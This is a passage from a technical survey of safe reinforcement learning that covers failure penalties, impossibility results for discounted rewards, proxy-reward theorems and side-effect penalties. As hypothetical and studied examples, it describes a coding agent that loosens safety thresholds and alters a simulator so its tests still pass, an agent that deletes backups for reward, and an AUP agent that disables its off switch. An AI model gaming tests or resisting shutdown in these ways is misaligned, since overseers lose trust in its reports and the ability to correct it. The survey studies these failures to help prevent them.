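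This guarantee requires adding up rewards without discounting. Suppose an agent outside the viability kernel must choose between an action that fails immediately with probability 30% and is otherwise safe forever, and one that leads to certain failure after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is $0.3C$ for the first and less than $0.007C$ for the second. For any large penalty the optimal agent picks certain failure, and raising the penalty widens the gap. Inside the kernel the problem doesn't arise, because the agent can avoid failure forever and so incur no penalty at any discount. But without discounting, runs have to end. The server agent can keep going forever, so it has no finite diameter and the bound doesn't apply to it.

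### Budgets for expected cost

For the server agent, the lifetime risk of the optimal policy drops from 100% to zero as the penalty $C$ passes the threshold. A designer who can accept a little risk therefore can't get it by setting a moderate penalty on either side of the threshold. At exactly the threshold, the two actions tie, and any mixture of them is optimal.

Massiani and colleagues show with a one-decision example that this is a general weakness of penalties. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take an action that earns 1 and then leads to failure. The designer allows failure at most 10% of the time, so the best permitted policy takes the action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, but it also makes all other policies equally good, including one that always fails and one that never does. A learning algorithm might therefore return any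 of them.

A *constrained MDP* instead builds a limit on expected cost into the problem, such as an average of at most 0.01 failures per run. The agent can meet this budget exactly by choosing at random, once at the start of each run, so that it takes the fast action forever in 1% of runs and the careful action forever in the rest. But of a million servers run this way, about 10,000 are certain to be destroyed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) objects to constrained MDPs for this reason and treats the requirement never to fail as the limiting case in which the budget is zero or the cost is infinite.

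Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) try to make a constraint hold with probability 1 by adding it to the agent's state and reshaping the reward to match. An agent that can see how much of its allowance it has used can stop before the allowance runs out. When the allowance is zero, as it is for a state the agent must never enter, there is nothing to track, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues give this as the reason a penalty can work for zero risk but cannot be relied on for a risk of 1%.

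### From the optimal policy to the trained one

These theorems apply to policies that are exactly optimal for the penalised reward, but training usually produces a policy that is only close to optimal. Suppose $p = 0.001$ and the penalty is 2,000, more than twice the threshold. The policy from the earlier example, which is careful for 1,000 steps and fast ever after, is certain to destroy the server eventually, yet its value is only 0.004 below the optimal 100.

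An agent that learns by trial and error also has to experience a failure before the penalty can affect it. If $p$ is one in a million, 100,000 fast actions will probably produce no failure. In the agent's data, the fast action then yields twice the reward of the careful one, however large the penalty is. When failures do occur, a penalty of a million among rewards of 1 and 2 makes the estimated values fluctuate widely.

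The proof by Massiani and colleagues relies on the penalty lowering values outside the viability kernel without affecting those inside. A neural network represents both with the same parameters, so changing one can change the other. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a network represents the values.

Thomas and colleagues trained four simulated robots with a penalty set by their formula. Three robots had to avoid falling over and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. The formula's guarantee no longer applied, partly because the agents averaged over their models' predictions. The researchers had found that planning for the worst prediction made the agents too cautious. The robots earned rewards similar to or better than those of robots trained with existing model-free methods and had a fraction of the violations, but they still had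 some. Fixing the penalty at higher values reduced violations further and slowed learning. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) combines the same formula with a learned estimate of future failure that lowers the task reward for risky actions. In seven simulated robot environments, agents trained this way had considerably fewer violations than agents trained with other methods, but did not avoid them entirely.

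Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate a suitable penalty from the values it learns. In a grid world with lava, where the agent sometimes slips, it learned a short or a long path to the goal depending on how often it slipped. When it slipped more often, the learned penalty grew, but the agent also failed more often because it started next to the lava. They also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. Methods based on constrained MDPs, which researchers usually test with cost budgets as high as 25, generally failed to minimise collisions when the budget was zero. The agents with the learned penalty were safer, and still reached the goal when they could do so safely.

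*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduces the method to one rule, which sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. The rule needs no tuning, and in experiments, agents using it learned safe policies in complex continuous control tasks. But it does not guarantee safety in general. For the server with $p = 0.001$, accurate values range from 0 in Failed to at most 182 in Working, so the rule would set a penalty of at most 182, far below the necessary 901.

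### Penalties for language-model agents

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, test penalties on language-model agents, where nobody can compute a threshold. Developers often train such agents on the outcome alone, for example on whether a program passes its tests. Many rules have no effect on the outcome, such as not phoning a customer outside business hours, so this training gives an agent no reason to follow them. Li and Shi add fixed software rules that check each action, subtracting a penalty for a forbidden one and adding a credit for a required one. (If a penalty instead depends on an overseer noticing the violation, the agent and the overseer are in a game with each other.)

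In simulated system administration and customer service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method broke rules in almost none, and their task success remained high. Li and Shi then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands inside containers. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete whole directories or drop a database.

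| Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, mean of five training runs | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalised agents took about three times as many productive actions as the unpenalised ones, so they did not become safer by doing less. The difference in task success is within the variation between training runs. But both kinds of agent failed at most of the tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a penalty would restrain a capable agent that would really benefit from a forbidden shortcut. The penalised agents still committed 0.66 violations per episode, or about two every three episodes, which is far from a guarantee of safety for an agent that runs for a long time.

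When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every training run. The agents had learned to avoid violations by not acting. This fits the theory. With no task reward, any positive penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and where inaction is safe, doing nothing is optimal.

The same collapse can happen to an agent that also has an outcome reward. The training method has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. When every attempt at a hard task fails, all of them get the same outcome reward and only their penalties differ. The attempts that did the least may then score highest. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalising specific forbidden actions, never a lack of progress, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative. They also start training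 with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, because an agent can't earn a credit for something it never tries.

Li and Shi phase out the penalties and credits once an agent complies reliably. After that, the theorems about penalties do not apply, because the remaining reward depends only on the outcome. A policy that breaks the rules can then also be optimal.

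## Why no discounted reward works in every environment

A penalty that deters the server agent at one failure probability can be too small at another, and changing the discount factor does not solve the problem. With a one-off penalty $C$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the careful action is the only optimal one when

$$C + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{p}.$$

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore helps as much as adding 900 to the penalty. But for any fixed $C$ and any $\gamma$ below 1, the fast action becomes optimal once $p$ is small enough. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, it is optimal when $p$ is below 1 in 1,999.

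No discounted reward works in every environment when the aim is to reach a goal, even if the reward depends on everything the agent has done so far. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove this in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* and note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

### The four-state proof

Alur and colleagues consider a designer who knows the states, actions, starting state and goal states, but not the transition probabilities. The designer must choose a reward and a discount factor from this information alone. The choice succeeds if, whatever the probabilities are, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the probability of reaching the goal. They describe a four-state world in which every choice fails.

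The four states are Start, Goal, Waiting and Dead. In Start, the direct action leads to Goal with probability $p_1$ and otherwise to Dead. The patient action leads to Waiting, where the agent stays with probability $p_3$ at each step and otherwise moves to Goal. The agent has no other choices.

Suppose first that $p_1$ and $p_3$ are both 1. The direct action then always reaches Goal and the patient action never does, so a reward that works must make the direct action worth more by some gap $\varepsilon$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step $t$ is worth at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 0.1, everything after step 757 is worth less than 0.05, which is half the gap.

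We can now lower $p_3$ by so little that the agent will almost certainly still be in Waiting at step 757. The patient action is then certain to reach Goal eventually, but its discounted value can rise by only slightly more than 0.05. We can also lower $p_1$ by so little that the direct action still has the higher discounted value. The agent that maximises reward therefore still takes the direct action, although it sometimes ends in Dead and the patient action never does. The proof doesn't limit how much of the history the reward can depend on, so it also covers rewards that depend on all of it.

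With a simple reward, the probabilities need not be extreme. Suppose the agent earns 1 on reaching Goal, $\gamma$ is 0.99, the direct action succeeds 90% of the time and the agent leaves Waiting with probability 0.1% per step. The direct action has a value of 0.9 and the patient one about 0.09. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect for agents that must reach a target while avoiding hazards, and notes that tuning the discount factor alone cannot remove it. The paper's method divides the value by an estimate of how much discounting has reduced it, but the result is not a certified bound on the probability of success.

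### The same argument for safety

For a safety version, suppose an agent can either keep a faulty server running, which destroys it with probability $r$ at each step, or attempt a repair, which destroys it with probability $q$ and otherwise makes it safe forever. If $r = 0$ and $q = 1$, running is safe and repair is fatal, so a reward that works must make running worth more. Now suppose $r$ is slightly higher and $q$ is lower by the same amount, such as one in a million. Running is now certain to destroy the server eventually, while repair has a small chance of saving it, so repair is the safest policy. But if the change is small enough for the chosen reward, the discounted values barely move and running is still worth more.

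Few designers would mind that mistake, because the server runs for a million steps on average before it fails. But discounting can also cause worse mistakes. The earlier agent, for example, preferred certain failure after 500 steps to a 30% risk of immediate failure. A bonus for attempting repairs could help in some environments, but any bonus small enough that the agent won't attempt a fatal repair is too small to help for some other values of $r$ and $q$.

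In these examples, every policy has some risk. If some policy is instead certain to be safe, a reward of −1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 for everything else works whatever the probabilities are. A safe policy is then worth 0 and any other policy is worth less, at any discount factor. For an agent that starts inside the viability kernel, the difficulty comes from rewarding the task as well. The original server agent can stay safe with certainty, but the fast action earns more task reward, and no fixed penalty outweighs the difference at every $p$.

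The impossibility also depends on an infinite horizon. If only the first $H$ steps matter, the designer can give a reward of 1 at step $H$ if the agent has stayed safe until then, and no reward otherwise. The expected discounted reward is then $\gamma^H$ times the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps, so maximising the reward maximises that probability in every environment. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, also work with finite runs and generate rewards automatically from formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always" and "until". Once a run violates a safety formula, the reward stays at zero or at a fixed penalty until the run ends, even if the agent can carry on.

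### Long-run average reward

Alur and colleagues also prove a positive result for infinite runs, using the long-run average reward instead of the discounted sum. The agent earns 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on. A run that stays safe forever averages 1, and a run with a violation averages 0, however late the violation comes. The expected average equals the probability of never violating the requirement. This holds in every environment, so the designer doesn't need to know any probabilities.

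If the agent can leave an unsafe state, as when a robot drives through a forbidden room and out again, the reward has to depend on whether a violation has already happened. A *reward machine* records this. It is an automaton that changes state as the agent acts and sets the reward according to its own state. Here it needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "violated".

However, a long-run average isn't affected by performance over any finite time. An agent that wastes its first million steps can have the same average as one that works from the start. An agent that destroys the server scores 0 whether it does so at step 10 or step 10 million. If the server's disk fills up after 30 steps whatever the agent does, every policy scores 0, so the agent has no reason to keep the server running for the first 29.

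This reward also gives the agent nothing for doing the task, and once a task reward is added, the penalty needed to keep the agent safe again depends on the environment. A one-off penalty has no effect on a long-run average, so the agent would have to receive a penalty $C$ at every step after a failure. Suppose the agent receives 1 per step while the server runs, and can attempt an upgrade that destroys the server with probability $q$ and otherwise safely raises the reward to 2 per step forever. Attempting the upgrade gives an expected average reward of $2(1-q) - qC$, which is below 1 only if $C > 1/q - 2$. The penalty must therefore exceed 8 if $q$ is 10% and 98 if $q$ is 1%. To avoid this dependence, the designer has to rank safety strictly above the task and use task rewards only to choose between equally safe policies, as Kolobov and colleagues do for dead ends.

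Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give a learning algorithm for rankings of this kind, but the top requirement must be one that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Safety requirements don't qualify, because a single step can violate them. They point out that one can turn any requirement into the permitted kind by asking only that it hold eventually. For safety, that would mean "from some point on, never enter an unsafe state", which allows any finite number of violations first. Their method also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it is bound to leave for good. This assumption excludes environments with permanent failures that the agent can avoid.

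### Why nearly optimal is not nearly safe

With discounting, a policy can be nearly optimal and still be certain to fail, like the policy described earlier that is careful for 1,000 steps and fast from then on.

Alur and colleagues call a reduction from one goal to another *robust* if every policy close enough to optimal for the new goal is also close to optimal for the original one. They allow the designer to alter the environment as well as the reward, for example by adding memory or ending runs at random, as long as the changes don't require knowing the transition probabilities. Even so, they prove that no robust reduction from safety to discounted reward exists if each step in the altered environment uses at most one step in the original.

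The proof relies on discounted reward being less sensitive than safety to small errors in a model's probabilities. The policy with the highest discounted reward in a slightly wrong model is still nearly optimal in the real environment, but the safest policy in that model may be far from safe. Suppose that in reality running the faulty server is perfectly safe and repair always destroys it, but the designer's model is wrong by one in a million about both. Repair is then the safest policy in the model.

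Now suppose a robust reduction exists. Because it doesn't use the probabilities, it produces the same reward for the model and for reality. In the model, repair must be the policy that maximises this reward. If the model's error is small enough, repair must also nearly maximise the reward in reality. Robustness then implies that repair is nearly as safe as possible in reality, which is false.

Long-run average reward does preserve near-optimality. If the reward is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards, a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best also has a probability of permanent safety within 0.01 of the best. But the average reward is as sensitive to errors in the model as that probability is, so an agent that optimises it in a slightly wrong model can still choose a fatal repair.

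### What a Markov reward can express

A related limit is that designers cannot express every task with a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose an agent passes door A and then door B, and must lock exactly one of them. If the state doesn't record what the agent did at door A, the total reward is one amount for the choice at A plus another for the choice at B. The totals for the two acceptable combinations then have the same sum as the totals for the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable combinations cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

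Rewards can still express safety. If the state records whether door A is locked, the designer can penalise the states in which both doors are locked or both are open. More generally, if some policy is certain to avoid unsafe states, a reward of −1 for unsafe states and 0 otherwise makes exactly such policies optimal. The impossibility result applies to safety when the state leaves out something that determines whether an action is dangerous.

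Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard that requires the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one in complex environments. By this standard, no single Markov reward can express "safety first, then the task" or "maximise the task reward subject to a limit on cost", except in trivial cases. They also note that a designer can choose a reward that makes any single policy optimal, if that policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

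Both statements are true of the server. With $p = 0.001$ and a penalty of 2,000, the careful policy is optimal. But suppose the server had a second safe action that earned 0.999 per step. Always taking it would be worth 99.9, while being careful for 1,000 steps and fast from then on would be worth about 99.996. The careful policy would still be optimal, but a policy that is certain to destroy the server eventually would score higher than one that never does.

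Skalse and Abate also study instructions about what the agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start" or "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable". For each environment, some ordinary reward expresses such an instruction, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the instruction doesn't really depend on the environment. Staying in the viability kernel is such an instruction, and it does depend on the environment because the transitions determine the kernel's boundary. Massiani and colleagues advise applying the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, so a designer who follows their advice has to find that boundary again in each environment.

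### Newer translations from temporal logic

Alur and colleagues left open whether reward machines with long-run averages can express every goal in linear temporal logic. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that they can. Their machine records which transitions the agent has seen, and its size grows exponentially. Some memory is necessary even if the designer knows every probability. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a reward without memory gives the same long-run average to a car that visited once long ago and to one that never visits.

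To learn the best policy for a long-run average, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with discount factors $1 - 1/k$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, each more accurately than the last. With probability 1, every solution from some stage onwards is optimal for the average, but that stage depends on the environment. For the server without a penalty, the careful action becomes the only optimal one when $k - 1 > 1/p$. This first happens at stage 1,002 if $p = 0.001$, and only after stage 1,000,000 if $p = 0.000001$. Kazemi and colleagues add the practical objection that most algorithms for discounted rewards become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

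*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses no rewards. It works directly with the probability of reaching a goal and starts with a guess for the smallest transition probability in the environment, which it halves at each stage. With probability 1, it produces only optimal policies after finitely many stages. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the guess is low enough from the tenth stage, but the algorithm cannot detect this.

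Other researchers accept discounting as an approximation. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) replaces the probability of permanent safety with a discounted version because it is easier to compute. Discounting at 0.99 gives the probability that the agent stays safe until a random stopping time, with a 1% chance of stopping at each step. An agent with a constant per-step risk of 0.0001 scores about 0.99, although its probability of staying safe forever is zero.

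### The order of the quantifiers

The results on penalties and the impossibility theorem are compatible because they make different kinds of claim. For a finite environment and an agent that starts in its viability kernel, the penalty results have the form

$$\text{for every environment, there is a reward that works.}$$

Alur and colleagues rule out the reverse order for discounted rewards:

$$\text{there is a reward that works for every environment.}$$

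In the first statement, the designer chooses the reward after learning the probabilities, and in the second, the designer chooses it before learning them. Several recent positive results also have the first form. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) shows that for each partially observable environment, some discount factor below 1 approximates the best probability of staying safe as closely as desired. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, each combination of environment and temporal-logic goal has a suitable discount factor and limit on rewards. Neither result provides a single discount factor that works for all environments.

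Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Safety is easier when the list of environments is finite and the agent starts in the viability kernel of each one, because the designer can use the largest penalty that any of them requires.

The list can even be infinite if the designer knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every non-zero transition probability. In an environment with $n$ states, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and can fail at all has a path to failure of at most $n-1$ steps. Its discounted probability of failure is then at least $(\gamma p_{\min})^{n-1}$. Putting this into the earlier bound gives one penalty that works in all such environments:

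$$C > \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)(\gamma p_{\min})^{n-1}}.$$

With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and every non-zero probability at least 1%, this penalty is about $10^{20}$ times the difference between the highest and lowest task rewards.

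## What happens when the reward leaves out some of the harm

The results on penalties assume that the designer has marked every unsafe state. Suppose the server agent can also delete the customers' backups, which frees disk space and permanently raises the reward for the careful action from 1 to 1.5 per step. The designer didn't think of this and penalises only Failed. With a discount factor of 0.99, deleting the backups adds 49.5 to the total discounted reward, so the optimal agent deletes them at once. A larger penalty for failure makes no difference, because deleting the backups doesn't make the server fail.

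A designer who notices a harm the reward leaves out can add a penalty for it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that such a penalty can typically rule out a harm once someone has identified it, but that a complex environment has too many possible harms to list in advance.

### A designer, an agent and an environment

In their model, the designer describes a goal once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then chooses a policy, and the environment produces an outcome, such as a full record of what happens to a company's software. The designer's true reward $r^*$ scores each outcome between −1 and 1. The agent, which knows the environment by the time it chooses, instead finds the policy that maximises a proxy $\hat r$. The designer may have written this proxy by hand or fitted it to human judgements. Both rewards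 depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist*.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore earn more reward by loosening the thresholds and changing the simulator so the code still passes, but this risks a catastrophic blackout.

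Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines, a policy chosen without information and a reward chosen without information. A policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there. The best such policy has an expected true reward of $V_0$. A very capable robot that maximises a *random* reward is more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The best reward chosen without information leads to an expected true reward of $\bar V$, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. Performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. This definition concerns average performance, so catastrophe in this sense is not the same as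 entering an unsafe state.

### How many bits a safe reward needs

The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information in bits, and the designer's description of the goal must be at least this long. The number $p$ measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. $D(a\|b)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a coin with probability $a$ of heads differs from one with probability $b$:

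$$D(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so a designer using only comparisons would need at least 4 million.

To see where the factor $1/p$ comes from, suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The proxy ranks one outcome highest in each group, and the agent pursues the top outcome of the attainable group. For the agent to do well on average, these top outcomes must be safe much more often than chance. Raising the probability that a given top outcome is safe from $b$ to $a$ takes at least $D(a\|b)$ bits. Rewards in different groups are independent, so the designer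 has to provide that much information for each of the million groups.

This requirement may not be prohibitive, because the bound counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes only about ten bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them, but terabytes are necessary only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The 4 million bits in the example amount to half a megabyte, which a large set of human judgements could plausibly supply.

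The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is harmful reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known clusters, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and $p$ becomes the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability were independent across outcomes, a cluster of a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, would contain an attainable one 63% of the time, and the factor $1/p$ would fall from a million to about 1.6. So the theorem shows that a safe proxy *can* require an enormous description, but whether it does for a real system depends on how harms cluster, which nobody has measured.

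The theorem does not cover rewards based directly on actions, such as the rules Li and Shi used to penalise destructive shell commands. The drawback of such rewards is that the designer has to know which actions are good or bad, whereas a reward based on outcomes can be given for curing a disease by a method nobody knew.

### Why a weaker agent can do better

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent can be useful with very little information about the true reward if its capability is limited. The agent starts from a distribution $P_0$ that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. It may then move to another distribution $P$, but pays for the distance:

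$$\max_P\;\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by $e^{\lambda v}$, where $v$ is its expected proxy reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give an expected true reward above $V_0$, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

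For example, suppose half the starting policies have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6, and nearly all the others have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. One policy in a million exploits a loophole and gets a proxy reward of 10 but a true reward of −1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
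| 2 | 99.1% | −0.99 |

Moderate optimisation pressure improves the average outcome, but slightly more makes it disastrous. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the agent is about 12,000 times as likely to use the loophole as it was without optimisation. Limiting an agent's capability can therefore prevent a disastrous average outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays out of an unsafe state that the reward leaves out.

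In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its original version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the agent keep learning the designer's preferences while it operates, for instance by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

### Unlimited optimisation of a nearly correct goal

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how a goal can be almost right and still lead to the worst possible result. In their model, humans and the agent each assign a value to every state of the world. Developers check that the two sets of values are similar and then deploy the agent, which shifts probability towards the states it values most. With unlimited optimising power, all the probability ends up on those states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if this drives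 expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation.

In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. Humans assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. Suppose the agent assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash a 1. If all four states are equally likely at first and the agent weights each by $e^{kv}$, where $v$ is the value it assigns to that state, the probability of a crash is 25% at $k=0$, 70% at $k=10$ and 99% at $k=50$.

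If humans regard no state as perfect, the agent's values can be catastrophic even if only one of them is wrong. A test that limits the share of states with wrong values can then rule out catastrophe only by allowing no errors. With 20 switches there are over a million states, so even a limit of one error per million states would allow a wrong value. If humans regard some states as perfect, with a value of 1, the agent's values can be catastrophic only if they are wrong about all of those states and at least one more.

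In a continuous world, tests of this type always fail. No matter how small and rare the allowed errors are, some values pass the test but have a narrow spike at the worst state. An agent can also go wrong even when it cares about everything humans care about. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may weigh them differently from the owner, and give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

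The two models differ most in what the agent can attain and in how they treat probability. In the railway model, the agent can bring about every state, so a device that made the crash impossible would also make the agent's mistaken value harmless. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the environment limits what the agent can attain, and the description is so long because the designer does not know those limits. Their theorem averages over possible true rewards and environments, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic values exist. Cross and colleagues note that their spike is unnatural and that they have no estimate of how often training would produce anything like it. The results complement each other, since Marklund and colleagues give an amount of information that a safe proxy must have, and Cross and colleagues show that being right about almost every state may not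 be enough.

### When a learned reward is accurate on average

Developers often learn a reward from data and then train a policy to maximise it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas summarises a mathematical analysis of a problem with this approach, known as *error-regret mismatch*. A learned reward can have a low average error on its training data while the policy that is optimal for it has high *regret*, meaning that it earns far less true reward than the best possible policy. This happens because that policy may concentrate on situations that the data barely cover.

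Even with only two actions, a learned reward with a small average error can lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose a safe action has a true reward of 1, a harmful action has a true reward of 0, and the harmful action makes up 0.1% of the data. If the learned reward is correct for the safe action but gives the harmful one 1.01, its average error is $0.001 \times 1.01$, or 0.101%. The policy that maximises this learned reward always takes the harmful action. To rule this out, the average error would have to be below 0.1%, the harmful action's share of the data.

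This agrees with the general results. If the data give every state and action some positive probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but the rarer the rarest case is, the smaller that error must be. In a continuous world, where no single state has positive probability, there may be no error small enough to guarantee low regret, which is why the narrow spike can pass every test.

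Collecting more examples of a particular harm doesn't solve the problem if there are many separate harms. Suppose the developer accepts an average error of 1% and there are 200 different harmful actions. However the data are distributed, at least one of these actions makes up no more than 0.5% of the data, so a reward model can overrate that action and stay within the limit. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests but can phrase a harmful answer in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. The training data will hardly contain some of these styles.

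Keeping the policy close to a reference model, as is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, doesn't remove the mismatch. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model has a weight of 1. If the learned reward is 20 points higher for the harmful answer than for the safe one, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time. This mistake in the learned reward hardly affects its average error on data from the reference model, because the harmful answer is so rare there.

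This worst-case analysis counts data as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits them, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas therefore treats the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### Penalising lost options instead of listing harms

Before these theorems, researchers had looked for a penalty that would cover harms the designer had not thought of. Many harms, such as a broken vase or a deleted backup, leave fewer options afterwards, so the designer could penalize the agent for lost options, whatever their cause.

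Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

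$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

This penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, unlike a simple penalty for irreversible actions. The server example has four states, since the server is Working or Failed and the backups exist or don't. Deleting the backups makes two of them unreachable. If time doesn't affect reachability and the penalty is applied once, it equals $0.5\beta$, which outweighs the gain of 49.5 when $\beta$ exceeds 99. The designer doesn't have to mention backups, but still has to choose a suitable weight $\beta$, which again depends on the environment.

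*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

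The auxiliary goals need not include the right one. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects that the reward did not penalize.

Both penalties can reward obstruction if they use the wrong baseline. Krakovna and colleagues placed an agent in a sushi restaurant where a customer was about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish away, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, it rescued the vase and then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step* avoided both problems.

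If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, a penalty for lost options alone does not discourage it from disabling the switch, because doing so preserves options. AUP therefore penalises gains as well, but the version that looked only one step ahead still disabled the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 to an auxiliary goal of staying on, and waiting one step before disabling the switch is worth 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1 rather than on the difference between staying on and being shut down. Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent plan several steps ahead with a model of the environment.

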